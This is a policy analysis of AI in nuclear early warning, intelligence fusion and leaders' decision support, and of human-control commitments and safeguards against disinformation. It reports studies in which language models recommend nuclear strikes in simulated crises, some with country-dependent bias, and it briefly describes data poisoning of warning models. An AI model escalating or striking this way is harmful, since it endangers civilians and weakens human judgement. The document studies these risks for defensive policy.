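- **Country.** Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine, so it is not necessarily a bias.
- **Added sentences.** One version of the prompt added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.
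- **Language.** The benchmark used only English. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where launching always wins. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

The effect of the added sentences is relevant to disinformation because a false report could put the same claim about national survival into a model's prompt. The increase of 4 to 8 points is much smaller than the difference between countries, but only a couple of sentences produced it. A forger could supply a whole file of fabricated reports, which nobody has tested in the benchmark.

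The multiple-choice format also left out the most useful response to a doubtful report, asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, for example by recommending diplomacy backed by pressure.

### More realistic scenarios

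Leo Keay considers Payne's scenarios too abstract to reveal much about real escalation. Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes simulations of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and of a 2035 war in several regions that also involves Russia. Keay gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, and it must weigh escalation against restraint. Keay repeats this hundreds of times under different conditions.

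In these simulations, a state usually considered being the first to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at stake. The strikes were mostly limited, and the wars tended to end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. If this is realistic, false reports about the battle, such as an invented collapse at the front, would also be dangerous, and data from missile-warning sensors could not disprove them.

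Keay says that human tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to similar conclusions. This agreement is limited support because the simulations themselves drew on human wargames, so the model may be repeating its sources. The article gives no figures for how often nuclear weapons were used. Keay's stated aim is to explore possible paths, not to predict which one a war would take.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

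One objection to all of these studies is that no state gives a language model this role. Payne agrees, and told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Peter Singer likewise argues that leaders will not hand over the launch decision, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

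Payne replies that strategists already use such models for decision support and will use them more as the models improve. Jensen and colleagues similarly argue that models may shape the assessments and options that reach a leader. This is a good reason to study the advice that models give, but it makes the benchmark more relevant than the tournament. A model that plays a president carries out its own choice, while an adviser has to persuade someone else to act.

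A model's advice could cause a nuclear strike only if a government consulted the model about a crisis, the model recommended a strike, and the leader followed the recommendation. These studies estimate only how often particular models recommend a strike under particular prompts. They cannot give the probability of war, and they do not show how a government with its own staff, intelligence and allies would use the advice. Even a 23% rate of nuclear recommendations would have little effect if officials routinely rejected them.

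Such estimates also go out of date quickly. Developers have since released newer versions of the models in Payne's tournament, and tendencies can differ even between models from the same company. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test, Fitoussi (2026) asked newer models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when the enemy civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A government would therefore need to test the exact model it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents.

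The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which NATO defence attachés faced an adversary played by AI. If such an adversary escalates more readily than a real government would, officers could learn to expect nuclear use and carry that expectation into a crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin would instead use the games to find faults in the models.

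Testing the third step, whether a leader would follow the advice, requires experiments with people. Researchers could give officials the same simulated crisis and randomly vary whether an AI adviser recommends a nuclear threat and whether one of the reports behind its advice is false. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models on human decisions as a subject for future research.

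## AI in early warning, intelligence and advice to leaders

False public content and bad AI advice can affect a nuclear decision only if they reach someone who takes part in it. How easily they could reach that person depends on where armed forces use AI. The three main uses are processing signals from warning sensors, combining many sources into an intelligence assessment, and summarising a crisis or proposing options for a leader. Public material has almost no way into sensor processing, but intelligence analysts routinely use it, so it can reach a leader's advisers through their assessments.

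| Use of AI | What is public about American systems | Could public material enter? | Who would check the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing sensor signals | In use, mostly as rule-based software | Almost certainly not during a crisis | Warning staff, with a second type of sensor |
| Combining sources | In use and expanding | Yes, if the sources include intelligence reports | Analysts, who may have hours or days |
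| Advising leaders | Official interest, but no confirmed use in nuclear decisions | Yes, through intelligence summaries | Advisers and the leader, perhaps within minutes |

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also repeated the commitment to keep a human in the loop. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts his plan to use AI with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI and promised only new technology for displaying and analysing information. In a 2024 speech on its website, the command had already said that it was exploring "all possible technologies" to modernise nuclear command, control and communications. These statements are good evidence of what the command wants, but they do not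 identify the systems its officers use.

### Conflicting accounts of AI in nuclear command

In January 2025, Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* described nuclear command and control as one area that had remained "off-limits" while the American military experimented with AI. The next month, 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command and control. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they broadly agreed that AI was already used in these systems, mainly for early warning and signal processing.

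Both accounts can be right, because they concern different stages and different kinds of software. The workshop participants were mostly describing "classic AI", in which people write the rules. Such a program might flag a heat source as a possible missile if it is bright enough and climbs fast enough. Rule-based software can process warning data for decades without any AI advising the president. The participants thought the United States was probably also exploring machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Breaking Defense was reporting on a debate about whether newer algorithms should help people interpret a possible nuclear strike.

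Paul Scharre, who spoke against the idea in that debate, once led the working group that established the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. In 2024, he and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, for example on cybersecurity for NC3. They also see modest progress towards human control of nuclear weapons, including a public agreement between China and the United States in November 2024, which they had called for.

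Their update is reassuring about the pace of AI adoption inside nuclear systems, but less so about false information. They list intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's main priorities for AI and say that American forces used AI for this in Iran. Because intelligence analysis produces strategic warning, AI could shape what a president believes about an adversary even if the Pentagon kept it almost entirely out of NC3.

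Old equipment is another reason for the slow pace. NC3 systems used floppy disks until 2019, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that much of the American system was too old to run current AI. Participants saw a chance to decide which uses to allow before the new equipment arrives. They knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals. A paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that modernisation must include AI as well as new hardware, provided that people keep meaningful control.

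AI could also enter nuclear systems without anyone deciding to adopt it. Ordinary computing increasingly depends on AI for basic functions, so a routine software upgrade might introduce it. An inventory of projects labelled "AI" could miss AI added this way.

### Processing sensor signals

According to Mishra and Reiner, missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and work out the missile's path, then pass the result to human operators, who validate it. Rule-based software is deterministic, meaning the same data always produces the same answer. If it raises a false alarm, engineers can rerun the data and find the rule responsible. Planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred such software because they can predict and verify what it will do.

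Developers are now applying machine learning to missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests using machine learning to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

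Cold War false alarms suggest that such software would help in some cases but not others. In 1983 a Soviet satellite reported sunlight as five missiles, an error that better classification might have prevented. Better classification would have made no difference in June 1980, when the American sensors were working correctly but a faulty chip corrupted the messages sent to command posts. Software that monitored those messages might have detected that the missile counts were random, but officers noticed this within minutes.

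The software at this stage processes measurements of heat and radio waves, so social media cannot enter it. An attacker would have to falsify those measurements or change how the software interprets them, and machine learning makes the second method easier. The Federation of American Scientists notes that input changes too small for a person to see can cause errors in a trained model, and that attackers can corrupt the examples it is trained on (data poisoning). An attacker could poison the data years before a crisis, and the model might behave normally until a particular pattern appeared. The warning staff's main protection would be a second sensor whose data is processed by a different program.

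Workshop participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI because the software mostly merges streams of data. That is reasonable for merging data, but a program that judged whether the data showed an attack would have far more influence, even though it might belong to the same part of the organisation.

### Combining sources into an assessment

NORAD uses a system called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, which lets operators assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner, citing a 2021 news report, explain that the data had previously stayed in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see it all together.

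Commercial sensor data is very different from social media, but it comes partly from equipment the armed forces do not own, so its reliability depends on how well companies protect their systems. The published description of Pathfinder mentions only sensors, and there is no public evidence that it takes in news or social media posts.

Newer projects may combine a wider range of material. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine information from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources, and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi does not say whether these other sources would include public ones. If they did, the same program could process a radar track and a claim from a social media post, and public information would no longer be fully separate from sensor data, even if every sensor worked.

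Combining sensor evidence with intelligence is most dangerous if the program reports a single score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000 and a faint sensor signal multiplies them by ten. Three intelligence items then arrive, and the program triples the odds for each, raising the reported probability to about 2.6%. If all three items come from one forged video, they should have almost no effect, and the correct figure is about 0.1%. An officer who sees only the 2.6% cannot tell that most of it comes from the forgery, but could question the intelligence if the program showed it separately from the sensor evidence.

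AI also helps produce strategic warning directly. Mishra and Reiner describe image-recognition software that looks for mobile missile launchers and submarines in satellite pictures, and language software that searches diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They also describe predictive tools that could use troop movements and supply lines to forecast threats. Analysts have good reason to use public material in all of this work, since companies sell satellite images and a leader's speech is evidence of the leader's intentions. A forger could therefore mislead them by altering an image or inventing a speech.

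Analysts can check such material against intercepted messages, agents' reports or new satellite images, and they usually have more time than warning staff. Workshop participants were less worried about AI output that people can check without time pressure. Analysts may still check it late, as in the close call over an AI-generated report about a Chinese ship.

Agahi gives a deadlier example from the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets much faster than before. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi attributes the strike to using AI assessments without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence. When software shortens the targeting process, people have less time to notice an incorrect record. However, the deaths alone do not show that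 AI selected the school, and incorrect records can mislead human planners too.

A conventional war can also affect nuclear decisions through equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear purposes. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in June 2025 that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An AI tool designed only for conventional war might recommend disabling such a satellite, or report that an enemy was about to do so. The satellite's owner could interpret an attack on it as preparation for a nuclear strike.

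### Summaries and options for leaders

Outsiders know least about AI that advises leaders. The Federation of American Scientists could not tell from public reporting whether American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) included any generative AI. Participants in its workshop considered AI riskier in planning, targeting and decision support than in maintenance or early warning, because the stakes are high and there is little reliable data to check the output against. They thought language models might be adopted sooner in related activities such as training, wargames and intelligence support. An officer who had used a model in every exercise might then want to use it in a real crisis.

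Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) interviewed 32 experts in nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. NTI, an American organisation that tries to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, began the study partly because its advisers worried that keeping a human in the loop might be necessary but not enough if AI made that person's information unreliable.

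Several interviewees feared that an adversary could attack the president's sources of information and cause "good decisions based on bad information". The adversary could try to provoke a mistaken nuclear retaliation or make the president doubt a report of a real attack. It could also spread doubt about whether American forces were ready, reliable or loyal. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, however, doubt about their own command system did not give players an immediate incentive to strike first.

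One interviewee worried that because a language model can instantly produce a detailed and polished briefing, a president might assume that experienced staff had weighed everything in it. Gaps and awkward wording in an ordinary briefing can show where its writers were unsure, but a model might write as fluently about a rumour as about a well-confirmed fact. Another interviewee warned that deepfakes of people the president trusts could arrive through insecure channels, along with false facts and false advice. The president's advisers could expose such a fake by calling the person it imitates, but only if the president told them about it.

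The interviewees also discussed attacks on the thousands of people who operate nuclear forces. Software could use the extensive personal data available from phones, apps and data brokers to send each person a different false message. Shaw and colleagues cite research in which a computer model given 500 of a person's social media actions judged that person better than a spouse could. One interviewee imagined a campaign of "digital decimation", prepared over years, that would reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10% or more when the attacker activated it. Because only the recipients would see the messages, commanders might not realise an attack was under way.

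These interviews help identify possible weaknesses, but they are poor evidence of how likely anyone is to exploit them. NTI reported a range of opinions without saying how many people held each one, and some interviewees came from its own board and advisory group. None of the concerns about presidential briefings came with an example from a real nuclear crisis.

Generative tools could also distort judgement when all their sources are accurate. A model can produce hundreds of vivid stories about how a crisis might become a nuclear war, and planners who read them every day may start to expect an unlikely outcome. The number of stories depends only on how often someone ran the model, so it is not evidence that war is likely. The games in which language models frequently escalated suggest that the stories might also be biased towards war.

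A model can also turn an ambiguous action into a confident statement about intentions. For example, if missile launchers leave their base during a crisis, a model might output an 80% chance that the enemy is preparing to strike, when the enemy may have moved them because it fears an attack. An analyst who wrote "we don't know why they moved" would give the leader better information, but the percentage looks more scientific and is easier to act on.

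The third danger is a feedback loop between two governments that use such tools. Suppose each side initially estimates the odds that the other will attack at 1 to 1,000. One side's software recommends a precautionary alert. The other side's software detects the alert, triples its estimate and recommends an alert in return, which leads the first side's software to triple its estimate too. After each side has detected four alerts, its estimate is 81 to 1,000, or a probability of about 7.5%. After six, the probability is about 42%. Neither side has decided to attack, and every report is true. A careful analyst would break the loop by recognising the other side's alerts as reactions to their own side's alerts.

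Nobody has documented these three effects in a nuclear crisis, and good design could reduce them. A model could list peaceful explanations for each military movement and warn when an adversary might only be reacting. NTI's study also suggests using language models to explore compromises that human negotiators might not consider. These benefits would depend on what officials asked for. An official who asked for attack scenarios would get them, and might not ask how the crisis could end peacefully.

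### Better accuracy and more time

AI's strongest potential benefit is recognising false alarms. NTI's interviewees often said that more sensors and better ways of combining their data could make warnings more accurate and timely. Less uncertainty in a crisis would also give leaders more opportunity to de-escalate. Currently, a small team has about three minutes to interpret data from several sources, and people under pressure make mistakes too.

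Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued for AI in a debate that Breaking Defense reported, thinks AI could give a president more time to decide by reducing the time officers spend working out what is happening. She wants computers to recognise patterns and calculate flight paths, but would leave the judgement to people.

On Blair's timeline, software that assessed the first satellite data instantly could give the president as many as ten minutes instead of seven. It could not speed up radar confirmation, because a radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above its horizon.

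Even if AI saves minutes of analysis, leaders might not get more time to decide. Some workshop participants feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. Others noted that governments can gain time without AI. For example, a president who decided in advance to wait for the first impacts would gain far more than three minutes.

Scharre's main objection is the lack of data. Developers normally train a model on many examples of what it must recognise, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack. Scharre argued that AI performs badly in situations outside its training data, so it would be likely to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis. General-purpose models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems, but nobody can test one on a real nuclear missile attack.

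The lack of training data is a more serious objection to using AI for some tasks than for others. Armed forces have recorded many missile launches in tests and conventional wars, as well as a great many harmless heat sources, so a model can learn to distinguish a launch from a fire or a reflection. But it has no examples of the pattern of launches in a nuclear attack, and very few of leaders deciding whether to start one. The case for using AI is therefore stronger for signal processing than for judging an adversary's intentions or recommending a response.

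Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, in this case computer-generated examples of attacks. One of NTI's interviewees urged great care in creating and validating it. Suppose a model correctly identifies all 10,000 attacks in a simulated test. By the method used earlier for crises without a launch, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. This limit applies only to attacks that resemble the simulated ones. A real enemy would try to do something that the developers had not simulated, and the test result cannot show how the model would respond to that.

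NTI's study also proposes a "multi-model rule", in which several different models examine the same data and vote. This applies the logic of dual phenomenology to software. Suppose three models each raise a false alarm for 1% of harmless events, detect 95% of real attacks and make errors independently of one another.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmless events that cause an alarm | Real attacks detected |
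|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1% | 95% |
| At least two of three agree | 0.03% | 99.3% |
| All three agree | 0.0001% | 85.7% |

The majority rule reduces both false alarms and missed attacks. Requiring all three models to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses one attack in seven. These results assume that the models fail independently, which is doubtful if developers trained them on the same synthetic attacks. If one in ten of each model's false alarms came from a flaw all three shared, the majority rule would produce false alarms for about 0.12% of harmless events, four times the rate in the table. The unanimous rule would produce them for about 0.1%, a thousand times the rate in the table. Buying the models from separate companies would not guarantee independence, because they may still have learned from much of the same data.

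Scharre warned that a system could work well for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, when conditions changed. By then, operators would have stopped questioning it because of its good record, as automation bias would predict. Petrov had more reason to doubt his computer, which was new, than an officer would have to doubt one that had been right for twenty years. Workshop participants added that staff who rely on software for years may lose the skill to do the work without it.

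### Russia, China and the Perimeter precedent

Very little public information exists about AI in Russian or Chinese nuclear command. At the Federation's workshop, experts on China said that the Chinese military appeared to be moving towards "intelligent" warfare under an increasingly centralised command. But they had little public information to go on and did not know whether President Xi shared the military's positive view of AI. The clearest public example from Russia is Poseidon, which is a nuclear-armed underwater drone rather than a warning system. According to SIPRI, it will reportedly operate autonomously once Russia deploys it.

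Secrecy about the use of AI in nuclear systems also creates risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes. A government may also assume that an adversary has connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. Forged documents or a fake interview with an engineer could strengthen that belief, and the accused government would find it hard to disprove without revealing how its command system works.

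Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing retaliation, is the main precedent for automating part of a nuclear launch. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its two triggers were a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership. Detecting these requires only sensors and fixed rules, so automating nuclear command does not require modern AI. Once triggered, the system would have given launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who might have had little information beyond what the system supplied.

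Perimeter was safer in one respect than a system that launches on warning. Its conditions included a nuclear explosion, so neither a false detection of missiles in flight, like the one in 1983, nor a fake video would have met them. Perimeter could also have made Soviet leaders more patient, since they could be sure of retaliating without acting on an uncertain warning. Its weakness was that an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion, combined with a failure of communications, might have looked like a successful attack on the leadership.

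By most accounts, Soviet leaders would have switched Perimeter on only during a crisis. They would have made that decision before any explosion, based on strategic warning, so false reports of a planned attack could have influenced it. Analysts generally believe Russia has kept the system in service, but its present condition and any use of modern AI in it are secret. Some American analysts now want to delegate more nuclear decisions to automated systems, and one article the Federation cites calls for an American "dead hand". If such a system responded to explosions, as Perimeter did, false public content could at most influence the decision to activate it. But a forged report could become part of the evidence for a launch if the system acted on an AI assessment that combined sensor data with intelligence.

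## Human-control commitments and safeguards against false information

Requiring a person to order every nuclear strike rules out systems that launch on an AI's assessment alone, but that person could still receive a forged report. Most official commitments on AI and nuclear weapons cover who makes the decision, and few deal with the information that person has.

### The official texts

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he suggested the United States rule out AI for decisions on nuclear use, and that Pentagon staff found the idea strange. The resulting sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain and France adopted similar wording. "Informing" is the most useful word in these texts for protecting against false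 information, because it extends the commitment to the warning and intelligence staff who brief the president.

The later statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, on 16 November 2024, is narrower and affirms the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi would not call this an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Both governments could keep human control over that decision while relying entirely on AI for their intelligence about each other.

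The main American law on the subject is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act. It establishes a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and lists three: the working of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The second safeguard protects against forged launch orders, which were already the least likely way for a fake to succeed. Vaddi thinks the third goes further than the earlier statements because it may require a deliberate step from each commander who carries out an order, not only from the president.

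In another respect Section 1638 is weaker than the 2022 review, because it doesn't cover the information used to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Congress even named early warning networks as something AI could strengthen. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, also interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while leaving the decision to use the weapons to people (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). Section 1638 also contains no penalty or reporting requirement.

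The next year's act had nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many are meant to speed up adoption, but one requires a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on AI. That committee could set standards for the intelligence tools that Section 1638 leaves out.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, comes closest to naming the problem of false information. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times and misleading AI outputs. The operative paragraphs, which contain the resolution's requests, deal only with human control and oversight. The Assembly demands both for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish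 policies that put them into practice.

The United Nations vote on the resolution, which is not legally binding, was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits, and Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan, which abstained, complained that the resolution missed risks outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). That criticism is fair, since most false information would enter from outside NC3.

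At an informal meeting in Geneva in June 2026, UN members held their first exchange on military AI under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States had voted against the broader resolution that authorised such a meeting, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

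The most recent commitment is the least clear. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. But in the same interview, Bessent described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

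| Commitment | Status | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | American policy | Launching without a human decision, or briefing the president with no human involvement |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Matching public statements | An AI system that decides to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 | Policy that Congress wrote into law | AI that weakens the checks on orders, or carries out an order without human action |
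| UN resolution 80/23 | Not binding | NC3 without human control and oversight |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | One official's oral account | A major military operation that no human approved |

Keeping these promises would prevent an automated version of the direct route, in which software mistakes false content for evidence of an attack and launches. The promises have little effect on the indirect route, because a president could raise alert levels in response to a forged recording without breaking any of them.

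### What it means to be "in the loop"

Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a president "informed only by screens driven by GPT" is still in the loop. Everyone agrees that "in the loop" covers the launch decision, but Lin asks whether it also covers the assessment of early warning data and recommendations about targets.

The human-in-the-loop commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review appears to cover warning data, because it mentions informing the president. But an officer who glances at an AI summary and forwards it also counts as a human in the loop. Lin therefore argues that the commitment does not guarantee "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

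If one model produces the warning display, the intelligence summary and the list of options, and a forged video causes an error in all three, the president will see consistent information and have full authority over the decision, but no way to notice the mistake. Stanislav Petrov was a useful check in 1983 because he knew things that were not part of the computer's assessment, such as how new the system was. To protect against false information, a definition of "in the loop" would need to include access to evidence that had not passed through the same software, and enough time to examine it.

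No government has adopted such a definition. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or on any means of holding one another to account. McGuire defends the principle on the grounds that it gives up little, because the gain from automating the launch decision would be small and the risk large. Both are right, and the commitment is worth having, but it does not solve the problem of disinformation.

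The promises also leave out conventional weapons that an adversary could mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. Lin's example is the American Aegis system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles. In 2008 the United States used an Aegis interceptor against a satellite after modifying its software and adding instruments. Aegis is already highly automated, and its manufacturer is adding AI. A Chinese warning satellite might detect an interceptor that AI had launched for some other purpose, and Chinese officers might conclude that the United States was attacking their satellites. The United States has made no human-in-the-loop promise for anti-satellite weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would apply if it does cover "any military decisions", which is a good reason to put it in writing.

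Lin doubts that states could verify an agreement on AI in nuclear command. Civilian companies lead AI development, inspectors cannot easily see what software does, and Russian and Western officials disagree about what counts as AI. Measures that improve the information itself are attractive partly because a government can adopt many of them alone.

### Hotlines and CATALINK

A hotline lets a government ask whether a threatening message is real, or explain an accident before the other side assumes it was deliberate. The best recent evidence for hotlines comes from May 2025, when India and Pakistan used the line between their directors-general of military operations to help end the fighting. This shows that an existing channel can help arrange a ceasefire, but it is weaker evidence that a call can correct a false belief.

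The main objection to relying on hotlines is that they can establish who is speaking but not whether the speaker is honest. In October 2022, for example, Russia's defence minister used calls to his foreign counterparts to spread a false story about a Ukrainian dirty bomb. Hotlines are therefore most useful against forgeries by a third party.

Communication lines can also fail when governments most need them, and a government that suddenly loses contact with an adversary may read the silence as hostile. The Institute for Security and Technology's answer is CATALINK. The description published with Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026) calls it a "resilient global communications system" to stop conflicts from starting or escalating. But CATALINK has not been tested in a crisis, and a more robust line does not help if a leader refuses to answer it.

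In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help if an AI system did something its government had not intended, because the other side might otherwise treat the act as deliberate. But the government would have to be willing to admit the malfunction, which could reveal a weakness during a military crisis.

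### Confirming leaders' statements

States could also bar officials from responding to a foreign leader's reported words, or changing the readiness of any forces, until someone has confirmed the words through a second channel. This would apply the logic of dual phenomenology to statements. It addresses the failure of December 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated Israeli threat. A single call to Israel, perhaps through an intermediary, would have revealed that the story was false.

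The evidence for such a rule comes from cases like this one, where checking would have been easy. Nobody has tested the rule in a fast crisis, and ministers with personal social media accounts can ignore it. It would also do nothing about genuine statements that mislead, such as Pakistan's contradictory announcements about the National Command Authority in May 2025.

Governments need a similar rule for their own messages. In Hawaii in 2018, one officer could mistakenly send a missile alert without anyone else's approval, and the checklist had no step for withdrawing it. Requiring a second person to approve an alert and preparing the retraction in advance would fix both faults. However, the second approval would slightly delay a real warning, which matters when a missile may be minutes away.

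### Marking the origin of media

Cameras and editing software can attach a cryptographically signed record to a file, showing which device or organisation produced it and whether anyone has altered it since. The record helps with both forged videos and genuine videos that people dismiss as deepfakes. These records become more useful as more genuine files carry them.

Suppose that forgers can never produce a valid provenance record and that 5% of genuine crisis videos have one. A missing record is then only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely for a fake as for a genuine video, so an analyst learns almost nothing from it. If 95% of genuine videos had a record, a missing one would be 1/0.05, or 20, times as likely for a fake. Provenance records are therefore a poor filter for eyewitness footage until nearly everyone uses them. They could help much sooner with official statements, because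 a government can sign all its own videos as soon as it decides to.

Ordinary labels have often failed to stop people from mistaking AI-generated content for real footage or photographs. People shared the "nuclear" lightning video and the depiction of a crashed satellite as real, although their creators had labelled them as AI-made. Even a perfect record of a picture's origin would not expose a false caption on a real picture, such as the photograph of a Russian reactor facility that Russia's foreign ministry used in its accusations against Ukraine.

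McGuire is more optimistic about detection. He told ChinaTalk that AI can also check whether something is AI-made or false, and that Grok, the chatbot on X, already identifies much of what is plainly untrue there. He thinks little about the problem is specific to nuclear weapons. His view may be right for fakes that circulate for days, but it is less convincing for claims about secret deployments or an enemy's plans, because a fact-checking model has no public evidence to compare them with.

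### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear and related systems to find ways that weapons could be used by accident, through misjudgement or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) proposes extending these reviews to AI in every nuclear-armed state. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, argues that older reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but that neither assumption is safe for AI.

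A review looks for hidden paths by which bad information can reach a decision. The false alarms of June 1980 are good evidence that such paths exist and that people can close them. A reviewer could have spotted the danger in NORAD's test messages before a faulty chip turned them into attack warnings. A similar review today would check whether a claim in a social media post can pass through an intelligence summary into a president's briefing, and whether the briefing would still show where the claim came from.

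Lin offers a checklist that reviewers could use. AI is less risky if the following conditions hold, and Lin treats them as the start of a discussion rather than a pass mark:

- the stakes are low
- companies already use AI for something similar
- a person has time to review the output
- someone can check the output against facts
- operators can switch the AI off without losing the rest of the system
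- there is a way to limit the damage from a failure

In Lin's tentative scoring, decisions on nuclear use fail almost every test. Situation monitoring, which includes missile warning and tracking world events, scores better, partly because Lin judges that people have enough time to review the output. That seems right for intelligence gathered over weeks, but doubtful for missile warning, where staff have about three minutes. Reviewers would need to score the two separately.

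The main objection to a review is that it describes a system on only one date. A supplier could update a model the following month, and Lin expects AI to enter mostly through individual programmes, below the level at which officials set policy. Secrecy is also a problem because a review that reassures one government cannot reassure its adversary unless some of the findings are public. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, though these could not stop a person from believing what the software reported.

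### More time to decide

Every check on false information takes time, so a longer decision period would make the other safeguards more useful. In Bruce Blair's timeline, the president deliberates for seven minutes and everything else takes about 20 minutes. If the missiles arrived in 20 minutes, the president would have to decide during the briefing or give up the option of launching under attack.

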